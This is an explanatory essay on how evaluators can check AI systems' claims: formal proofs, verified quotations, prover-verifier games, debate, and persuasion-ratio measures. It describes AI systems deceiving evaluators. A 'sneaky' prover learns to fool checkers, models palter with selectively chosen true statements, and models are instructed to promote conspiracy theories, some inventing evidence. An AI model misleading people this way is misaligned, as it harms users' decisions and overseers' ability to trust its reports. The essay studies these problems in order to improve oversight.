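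The best-supported major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The proof takes 199 pages, but the formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function. Leech and colleagues therefore think the statement is unlikely to be misleading, and they also cite a separate replication of the Lean check.

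Further support came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis puts the real part of every zero in question at exactly 1/2, so it implies the October result. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. This supports the October conclusion without relying on OpenAI's 199 pages.

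Results without Lean proofs have much weaker support. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the release to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. No outside group appears to have reviewed the whole release.

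Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, because the number of failures affects how far readers can trust an unchecked proof. If the model wrote a plausible but wrong proof for 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it did not really solve, that would add about 36 false results to a release of a few hundred. The number of failed attempts doesn't matter for a result with a Lean proof and a faithful statement, because Lean would reject a wrong proof.

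A check of this kind can also get experts to read work they would otherwise dismiss. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A short formal statement with an accepted proof gives such a reader a reason to keep reading, even if the paper is badly written.

It can even settle a question for people who don't understand the proof. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem, and accepted the result on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to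 fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Like Erdős after the simulation, they accepted a conclusion without claiming to see why it was true. Other people can now check the same code, but most will still rely on experts to tell them what the statement means.

### Answers with quotations

Few everyday questions have a formal proof, but a document often answers them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), describes GopherCite, a model that backed up its answers with quotations. GopherCite received pages from a search engine, wrote an answer and quoted a supporting passage. The software guaranteed that the quotation matched the page word for word. People then compared answers and judged whether each was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments,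 used it to train GopherCite, and let GopherCite decline to answer when the reward model gave its answer a low score.

People rated 80% of GopherCite's answers as high quality on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues warned, however, that a claim with supporting evidence may still be false.

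AI systems that search the web now routinely cite sources, but the user often has to do the checking that GopherCite's software did automatically. Wu and colleagues' 2025 study of medical questions, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Newer models may do better. A program can easily remove invented quotations by comparing them with their sources, but someone still has to judge whether a real quotation supports the claim.

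Quotations help with a surprising truth when the evaluator hasn't seen the right document, but they help much less when the truth is a new discovery. Nobody has written about the drug interaction yet, so the honest system has nothing to quote, while a human simulator can cite current guidelines that call the combination safe. In GopherCite, an answer also had to seem plausible to the raters, so the reward still depends partly on what the evaluator already believes.

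### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that a weaker evaluator can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged them.

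In each round, they first trained the verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that fooled it. The next verifier was trained on the sneaky solutions so that it would learn to spot them. This rewarded the helpful prover for writing solutions that the verifier could tell apart from convincing wrong ones.

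During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, even though training never used their judgments. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the same procedure also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

Training a prover only to get the right answer gave higher accuracy but made its solutions harder to check. Whether checkability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many errors the evaluator would otherwise miss. Suppose a model trained only for correctness solves 95 of 100 problems, and people catch one of its five errors. A model trained to be checkable solves 90, and people catch eight of its ten errors. The second model makes twice as many errors, but only two go undetected instead of four.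 It would probably be the better choice in medicine, though not for someone who doesn't intend to check its answers.

Because the verifier learns from correct answers, it can learn to accept a solution that looks wrong at first, which an evaluator who simply trusts a prior can't do. But developers need an answer key to train it, and they have to hope that clear writing learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them. In grade-school mathematics, the evaluator also rarely has a strong belief that the prover must overcome. A prover might fail to persuade a confident but mistaken physician, however clearly it wrote.

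### When a few checks mislead the judge

In a small experiment with AI debaters, a judge that could check a few facts surprisingly did worse than one that could check none. The experiment used 106 questions about three fictional worlds, so the judge could not know the answers in advance. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read a page-long description of a world and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which had not read the description, could then ask another model whether the text supported particular statements. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates in each case.

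| Questions the judge could ask | Large judge (70B) | Small judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the large judge made no mistakes, but this covered only 39 debates.

Two problems explained most of the failures in debates that the judge got right without checks but wrong with them. The first, which was more common with the large judge and accounted for about 60% of its failures, occurred when the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the answering model said it was false. In one case, the text said that one side had paid a penalty and did not mention any dispute. The judge asked whether that side had paid "without dispute", and the model answered no, when it should have said that the text did not address this. The judge then held the answer against the honest debater.

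The second problem accounted for about 80% of the small judge's failures. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a yes, and concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. If 95% of an honest debater's statements are true and 75% of a dishonest one's are, confirming a single statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.27. A judge who started out 50% confident that a debater was honest should therefore move only to 56%. The small judge apparently gave such confirmations far more weight.

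More careful wording might fix the first problem, and better judges should have less trouble with the second. The experiment used fairly weak models and invented worlds, so it can't show how often people would make these mistakes about real questions. It does show that a reliable check can still mislead an evaluator who picks the wrong statement to test. A system that knows which statements an evaluator is likely to check can mislead the evaluator this way even if all those statements are true.

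### Truths without a cheap check

Some surprising truths are hard to verify. Suppose the two drugs together raise the risk of a fatal reaction from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A randomized trial would need about 47,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no ethics committee would let researchers give patients a combination they suspect is deadly. The physician could ask for an analysis of records from other hospitals instead, but that would be weaker evidence, because patients who take both drugs may have already been sicker.

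She may also be unable to interpret the check. If she can't tell whether the analysis properly accounts for how sick the patients were, rerunning the code will show her only that it produces the same number again. She can ask a statistician, but then she is relying on expert testimony, which is at the bottom of the table. A Lean proof has the same weakness for someone who can't read the statement it proves. Misunderstood checks can also do harm, as when the participants in Recchia's experiment searched online, found nothing against a wrong answer, and grew more confident in it.

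The choice of which claims to check also matters. People tend to ask for evidence when a claim surprises them and accept familiar claims without it. In the earlier example of 100 questions, suppose the evaluator can run and understand a check on 4 of the 10 they would otherwise get wrong. This removes the reason to lie about those 4, but a system that tells the truth only where it expects to be believed still scores 6 points higher than the honest reporter by lying about the other 6.

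Developers could close this gap by refusing to reward any unchecked answer, even one the evaluator already believes. On the 6 remaining questions, the honest reporter and the human simulator would then both get no reward, so training would no longer favor the falsehood. But developers would also have to withhold reward from many ordinary correct answers that nobody has time to check.

Either way, a system that can choose what to report will learn to prefer truths that are easy to verify. Formal proof has widened the range of such truths. Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples, which are often the easiest to check by hand. Outside mathematics, the range is still narrow. A hospital that rewarded only checkable findings would get many reports of billing errors, which anyone can look up, and few of faint patterns like the one behind the drug warning.

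## Misleading with true statements

A physician can verify every statement in an AI system's drug warning and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the system chose which statements to include. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which leaves out something relevant. One of the paper's examples is a January 1998 interview in which President Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so the sentence was true, but many viewers took it to mean that there had never been one.

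Paltering takes several forms, which speakers often combine. In these examples, a system defends a false warning about two drugs.

| Form | What the system reports | What the physician doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | At three hospitals, more patients died on both drugs than on either one alone | Nine other hospitals found no difference |
| Missing context | Patients on both drugs died twice as often | Those patients were already much sicker |
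| Implication | Two patients died within a day of taking both drugs | Both died in a car crash |
| Emphasis | A page about individual deaths, then one line about a large, reassuring trial | The trial is far stronger evidence than the deaths |

Rogers and colleagues found that many negotiators would rather palter, or mislead with true statements, than lie, and that palterers found their behavior easier to justify. People who learned that someone had misled them this way judged it about as harshly as lying. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) suspect that paltering does more harm in total than lying, because it is harder to prove and therefore safer to attempt. Training could also lead AI systems to palter. If developers penalize only false statements, a system that benefits when someone reaches a false conclusion does best to support that conclusion with true statements.

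### Five heads out of twenty tosses

Suppose a coin is fair, but an advocate claims it lands heads 90% of the time. The advocate tosses it 20 times and shows the evaluator a genuine video of five of the tosses, all of them heads.

An evaluator who thinks these were the only tosses compares how likely five heads in a row would be with a biased coin and with a fair one. The probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for a coin with a 90% chance of heads, and 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, for a fair coin. The likelihood ratio is about 19, so an evaluator who gave the claim a 5% chance beforehand should raise that to 50%.

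An evaluator who knows that the advocate could choose from 20 tosses should instead ask how often the advocate would have five heads to show. A fair coin gives at least five heads in 20 tosses 99.4% of the time, and the biased coin almost always does. The likelihood ratio is about 1.006, so the evaluator should stay at 5%.

Both evaluators saw the same video. They needed to know how the advocate picked the tosses, and examining the video more closely would not have told them. An honest advocate also does worse by showing only a selection. If the coin were biased, 20 tosses would typically give 18 heads and 2 tails, and the full record would have a likelihood ratio of about 1,570. That would raise an evaluator's probability that the coin is biased from 5% to nearly 99%.

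### When silence counts as bad news

An evaluator can try to protect herself by assuming the worst about anything the advocate leaves out. A buyer, for example, can assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in work published the same year, showed that under certain conditions this skepticism forces advocates to reveal everything.

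Suppose a system has analyzed the two drugs and wants the physician to think they are dangerous. Its result would lead her to put the probability of danger at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and she initially considers these results equally likely. The system can show the result or hide it, but it can't fake one. If she learned nothing from silence, she would stay at the average, 50%, so a system with a result of 70% or 90% does better to show it. Silence then means 10%, 30% or 50%, which average 30%, so a system with a 50% result shows it too. The average for silence falls to 20%, so a system with a 30% result also shows it. Only a system with a 10% result gains nothing by showing it, and the physician correctly reads silence as 10%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

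The argument assumes that showing the result places no burden on the system, that the physician draws the right conclusion from silence, that the system knows which results she will count as favorable, and that she knows it has a result to show. Suppose instead that she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the system has analyzed the drugs, so its silence could mean that it has no result. A system with a result of 50% or more still shows it, but one with 10% or 30% hides it, and the physician responds to silence by lowering her estimate to 41%. That estimate is much too high if the system is hiding a 10% result and too low if it has no result, since she should then stay at 50%.

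Doubt about what the advocate has seen also weakens honest evidence. Suppose an advocate makes only five tosses, gets five heads, and shows all of them. If the evaluator thinks it just as likely that the advocate made 20 tosses and showed only five heads, she should raise her probability only from 5% to about 7.5%, even though five heads from five tosses would justify 50%. Evaluators of AI systems are usually in this position, because they seldom know how many analyses a system tried or what it learned in training and didn't mention.

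A rival advocate could point out what the first one hid. Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed such competition in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need it, and it is not generally enough for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But they also found that when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and sophistication. This supports debate between AI systems, provided that the rival has seen the same evidence.

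### Choosing which evidence to check

Even an evaluator who knows exactly what evidence exists may have time to check only some of it. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied what rule a listener should follow in that situation. This example is similar to one of theirs.

Five hospitals, A to E, have each compared death rates. The warning is right if at least three found more deaths among patients taking both drugs. The system knows all five results, but the physician has time to check only two. The 32 possible patterns of results are equally likely, and the warning is right in half of them.

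| Physician's rule | Right warnings accepted | Wrong warnings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the system can point to any two hospitals with more deaths | 16 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| The same, but both must come from A, B and C, or both from D and E | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Pick two hospitals at random and accept if both found more deaths | 7 of 16 on average | 1 of 16 on average |

Dividing the hospitals into two groups reduces the number of wrong warnings accepted from ten to four without rejecting any correct ones. If three hospitals found more deaths, at least two are in the same group, so the system can always point to a pair within one group. If only two did, they are often in different groups, so the system has no such pair to point to. Random checks catch more wrong warnings but reject more than half of the correct ones, because they don't use the system's knowledge.

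The grouped rule can feel unfair because if a system points to hospitals A and D, the physician must reject two genuine findings. She has to announce the rule beforehand and keep to it. She must also know that there are exactly five hospitals, a kind of knowledge the evaluator of the coin lacked.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI model can mislead people when its instructions limit it to accurate arguments. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their confidence that the theory was true between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An automated fact check classified 91% of the theories as false. Each person then chatted with a model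 that argued either for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated their confidence again.

The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first, second and fourth experiments. In the third, they required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The last column of the table covers claims that supported the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
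|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, its arguments for a theory raised belief about as much as its arguments against one lowered it, although very large changes were more common with arguments against. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the effect of its arguments for a theory by about 60% on average, but did not significantly change the effect of its arguments against one.

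Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's. A system trained to win approval for a false answer might be less likely to end up arguing against it.

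Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to paltering. Most of the model's claims were accurate even when it was free to lie. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, promoting a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The researchers did not register a separate plan for the third experiment, and they call its results exploratory. A few false claims also remained, which may account for some of the effect.

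The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which followed the instruction to promote a theory only 21% of the time. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, though the other three models in that experiment mostly complied.

People's posting intentions changed differently from their beliefs. After arguments against a theory, the share who said they would publicly post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by much less, and none of the increases were statistically significant.

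In the first two experiments, people rated the model's arguments as stronger and less adversarial when it promoted their theory. But across all four experiments, in conversations where the model followed instructions, overall ratings were slightly higher when it argued against the theory. The results don't show whether training a model on this kind of approval would favor promoting people's theories or arguing against them.

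After a conversation promoting a theory, people had a second one in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this left them about 6 points less convinced of the theory than when they started. The model making the corrections had the full transcript and the earlier instructions to mislead, which an evaluator normally doesn't have. It would also have less to correct if every claim were true.

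These results are encouraging for honest systems, since the accuracy requirement barely reduced their ability to correct people. But the participants were unsure of their theories, and the corrections mostly repeated facts that anyone can look up. The researchers measured accuracy with an AI model that searched the web. That method would probably give a low score to the drug warning's central claim, because nobody has published it yet.

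### More claims and less accuracy

A system can also persuade by making more claims than anyone will check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement on one of 707 issues from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. In most conversations the model's task was to persuade, using one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

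Of the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of these claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

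The models' claims were mostly accurate. An AI model with web search rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. When told to focus on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

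One method in this study resembles training on approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used its predictions to pick the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, strategy and training. Conversations with that combination averaged 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

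The false claims may have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. If a model persuades mainly by making many claims, it may keep much of its persuasive power without the false ones. However, the study used political statements with no correct answers, so it can't show how often such a model would lead people to a false conclusion.

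Many weak claims can add up to a strong but unjustified case. Suppose an evaluator hears 25 true claims for a conclusion and treats each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Their combined ratio is 1.2²⁵, or about 95, which would raise her confidence in the conclusion from 5% to 83%. But if the system could find 25 such claims just as easily for a false conclusion as for a true one, the combined ratio is 1 and her confidence should not change.

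### Contrary evidence, selection rules and full records

An evaluator could reject any message that might be a palter, but this can create more errors than it prevents. In Schauer and Zeckhauser's example, 5 of every 100 messages are palters. If screening catches all 5 but also removes 10% of the 95 truthful ones, the evaluator avoids 5 errors and makes 9.5 new ones. If both kinds of error count equally, this screening is worthwhile only when more than about 9% of messages are palters. Schauer and Zeckhauser prefer small penalties to a speaker's reputation that add up, because one suspicious statement may be innocent but a long series of them probably isn't.

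Developers could instead require a system to include the strongest evidence against its answer. This helps only if the system can't choose a weak example. If the advocate adds one tail to the five heads, and the evaluator thinks those six tosses are all there were, the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 3.8. Her estimate still rises from 5% to about 17%, when it should hardly change. An opponent with access to the same record would have more reason to report how many tails there were. The requirement should also apply to familiar answers. A human simulator that repeats the guidelines and calls the drugs safe would then have to mention the pattern of deaths, but developers can't enforce this if only the system has found the pattern.

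Another option is to make the system explain how it selected its evidence. "I made 20 tosses and am showing you five heads" would correct the evaluator's mistake but leave her with almost no evidence. It is more useful for the advocate to commit beforehand to five tosses and show all of them, because five heads then have a likelihood ratio of 19. Someone must still confirm that there were no earlier tosses. Developers can log every search and calculation an AI system runs, which no one can do with a human advocate, but the log won't show what the system recalled from its training and decided to leave out.

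Access to the whole record solves the problem for 20 tosses, but nobody can read millions of patient records, so the evaluator has to sample them. If ten of the 20 tosses were heads, five tosses picked at random would all be heads only about once in 62 tries. But sampling works poorly when the evidence is rare. Suppose the drugs doubled the risk of a fatal reaction to 2 in 1,000, as in the earlier example. A random sample of 100 patients would contain no such deaths about 82% of the time, compared with 90% if the warning were false, so the physician would learn very little from it.

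### Honest summaries under a completeness rule

A strict rule might fail any answer that omits a relevant fact. But the honest system has to fit its drug warning on one page, so it must leave out nearly everything. Suppose it omits 40 minor findings that slightly weaken its case but wouldn't change the conclusion, and an auditor has a 5% chance of noticing each omission. The warning would then fail the audit about 87% of the time. A system that repeats the guidelines might omit only two contrary findings that the auditor could recognize, because only the honest system has discovered the main evidence against the guidelines. Its answer would fail about 10% of the time, so the rule would reject the correct answer far more often than the mistaken one.

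The honest system could pass by attaching everything, but the physician wouldn't read thousands of pages. Burying a fact among thousands of others is also an effective way to mislead someone with true statements.

A better rule would judge an answer by whether the omitted material would have changed the reader's conclusion. Developers could test this on a small sample of answers by comparing the conclusions of people who read only the summary with those of specialists who studied the full record. If the summary left readers 83% sure that the drugs were dangerous and the specialists were 80% sure, the summary would pass despite its omissions. The video of five heads would fail, because it leaves a trusting viewer 50% sure, while a full record with ten heads and ten tails would reduce that probability almost to zero.

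This comparison is expensive, and it works only if specialists can understand the record. If they couldn't find the faint pattern behind the drug warning, they might still give the warning a 5% chance of being right after weeks of study, and the honest summary would fail.

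## Testing whether the argument would also have worked for a falsehood

An evaluator who can't tell what an AI system left out can still ask how often its arguments convince people of things that aren't true. Developers can measure this on questions with known answers. They have the system argue for the right answer in some conversations and a wrong one in others, count how many evaluators it convinces, and calculate

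persuasion ratio = share convinced of true claims ÷ share convinced of false claims

Bayes' rule gives the belief an evaluator should hold after finding an argument convincing. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how often the system convinces evaluators when it is right divided by how often it convinces them when it is wrong. If a system convinces 80% of evaluators when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, an evaluator who started out 50% confident that it was right should become only 57% confident, however conclusive the argument felt.

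| Convinced when right | Convinced when wrong | Ratio | From 50% to | From 5% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 7% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 30% |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 99% | 81% |
| 8% | 1% | 8 | 89% | 30% |

The last row has the same ratio as the second, but its system fails to convince 92% of evaluators even when it is right. An honest reporter rewarded for approval would do badly with such arguments, so developers need both percentages as well as the ratio.

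Developers could also base the reward on how strongly the evaluator should believe the claim given the ratio, instead of how strongly the evaluator reports believing it. Unlike a belief-change penalty, this would give more reward to a surprising truth argued in a reliable way than to a falsehood argued in an unreliable one. But with a ratio of 8, the surprising truth would receive a reward of 0.30, while a falsehood the evaluator already believed at 95% would receive 0.95. The surprising truth would need a ratio of 361 to receive the same reward.

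### Symmetric and asymmetric persuasion

The blogger Scott Alexander drew a similar distinction in a 2017 essay about political argument. He called violence and rhetoric symmetric weapons because they help whoever uses them best, right or wrong. He called logical debate asymmetric because it gives some advantage to the side that is right. Tom Davidson, who researches risks from advanced AI, later applied the idea to AI persuasion. A symmetric technique persuades people of truths and falsehoods about equally well, so its persuasion ratio is close to 1, while an asymmetric technique works much better for truths.

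An argument for a true conclusion can still be symmetric, meaning that it would also have worked for a falsehood. Vos Savant's version of the Monty Hall problem with a million doors, only two of which stay closed, makes switching seem obviously right. If the host had instead opened the other doors at random and happened to reveal only goats, the odds between the last two doors would be even, but the picture would look the same and would probably convince many of the same people to switch. A simulation is more asymmetric, because its results would change with the host's rule.

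Davidson suggested training one AI to persuade people of both truths and falsehoods, and another to learn which features of the first AI's arguments tend to accompany false conclusions. People would check samples of the second AI's work. For instance, the second AI might report that a technique appeared three times as often in similar conversations when the first AI was lying. An evaluator who was 50% confident in a claim should then lower that confidence to 25%.

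This test would be fairer to surprising truths than a fixed list of manipulative cues. Telling a physician to doubt the medical literature would count against a system only if lying systems did so more often than honest ones. Honest systems would also have a reason to find techniques that liars can't copy. But developers would have to build an AI that is good at deceiving people, and anyone who obtained its list of techniques could use them.

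### Better-informed evaluators and further argument

Other tests depend on what the evaluator would think under better conditions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes calling an AI's statement deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have, roughly, the relevant information and enough time to think. Like the earlier rule about omitted evidence, this test would reject the video of five heads but could accept an honest one-page summary.

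The semi-ideal standard applies to a single statement, so nobody has to find a false claim for comparison. But someone has to predict what a better-informed evaluator would think. A physician who gives the warning a 5% chance of being true will probably expect a better-informed physician to reject it too.

Developers could replace some of this guesswork with an experiment. Suppose a system convinces 80% of evaluators when its claim is true and 60% when it is false. The developers then give everyone who was convinced a week to study the full record. If 90% of those who accepted a true claim still accept it, but only 30% of those who accepted a false one do, the lasting success rates are 72% and 18%, and the persuasion ratio rises from 1.33 to 4.

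In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed market making, a way to predict what an evaluator would end up believing after further argument. One AI model, the market, predicts how likely the evaluator will think a claim is after hearing all the arguments. Another model, the adversary, earns reward for finding arguments that change the market's prediction. They continue until the adversary can no longer change the prediction much. The evaluator then reads the arguments and gives a final judgment, which developers use to train the market.

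Suppose a misleading argument would raise the physician's belief in a false warning from 5% to 70%, and a rebuttal would then lower it to 8%. A well-trained market would predict about 8% from the start, so nothing would be gained by making the misleading argument. For a true warning that survived every rebuttal, the market might predict 85%, even while the physician's belief was still 5%. Similarly, a good market would have predicted that Erdős would eventually accept the Monty Hall answer.

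The market still predicts what a person will believe, and a belief can be false even if it is stable. If an argument made the physician distrust everyone who spoke afterwards, none of their rebuttals would change her mind. A true claim would also fail if she could never follow the case for it.

### More persuasive debaters and more persuasive advocates

Experiments that assign AI models to argue both sides show how much persuasion favors the truth in practice. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. AI models argued in debates or as single advocates and could quote the story. Software marked each quotation that matched the text.

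| Judge | No help | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% correct | 76% correct |

In a debate judged by people, a debater won 88% of the time with the right answer and 12% of the time with the wrong one, a ratio of about 7. For the single advocate, overall accuracy gives only a lower limit on this ratio. The advocate was right in about half of the conversations, so 78% accuracy means it persuaded judges about 56 percentage points more often when right than when wrong. If it always persuaded them when right, it did so 44% of the time when wrong, so the ratio was at least 2.3. With AI judges, the gap was only 8 points, and the ratio could have been as low as 1.09.

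Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 32 arguments and having another model pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates, where it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when they heard a single advocate, where it helped wrong answers more. The researchers suggest that earlier training had made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on incorrect ones.

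Training on approval also selects for whatever persuades the evaluator. A single advocate's persuasion ratio could therefore fall during training, and if it did, the ratio developers measured before training would be too favorable. The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now old, so the direction of these effects matters more than their size.

Much of the truth's advantage came from evidence judges could trust. AI judges became less accurate when the models argued without quotations, and were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

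### Persuaders who know the answer

In February 2025, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States as quiz takers or persuaders for *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from trivia, questions whose wrong answer was made up, and short-term forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders could win bonuses worth twice their basic pay.

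| Persuader | Chose the answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.94 |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.41 |
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.36 |

The AI was better than people at persuading quiz takers of both right and wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong answers, so its ratio was lower. Even a ratio near 2 is unimpressive here, because people who heard no arguments chose right answers 2.36 times as often as wrong ones (last row). The comparison is approximate, because forecasts were scored by whether recent trends would continue for the first two rows and by what happened for the last row.

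A better measure would count only people whose minds changed, but quiz takers gave no answer before the chat. The results of people who took the quiz alone can be used for a rough estimate. Without help, 29.8% of answers would have been wrong, and Claude's arguments for the right answer reduced that by 12.2 points, or about 41% of the errors. Its arguments for the wrong answer reduced the share of correct answers, which would have been 70.2%, by 15.1 points, or about 22%. The ratio of the two reductions is 1.9. Even this ratio may be too favorable to the AI, since people who would have answered wrongly were probably less sure of themselves and easier to persuade.

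### Confidence protects people mostly when they are right

Studies that record people's answers beforehand allow a cleaner calculation. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the first three with students and the last with adults recruited online. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an AI model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) that was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things. In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser instead.

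The table below compares their results with those of the single advocates in two studies described earlier, one on COVID-19 claims and one on science and technology. It counts only people who initially disagreed with the advocate or adviser.

| Who argued | Convinced of the truth | Convinced of a falsehood | Ratio | A 5% belief should become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advocate, COVID-19 | 75% | 51% | 1.47 | 7% |
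| AI advocate, science and technology | 41% | 44% | 0.93 | 5% |
| AI adviser, four experiments combined | 81% | 71% | 1.14 | 6% |
| AI adviser, fourth experiment only | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 6% |
| Human adviser, fourth experiment | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 9% |

These ratios are so close to 1 that being convinced by an AI advocate is hardly any evidence that its claim is true. The human advisers had a better ratio only because they were much worse at defending falsehoods. The differences between the studies also depend on the questions and the people, so the table isn't a ranking of the models.

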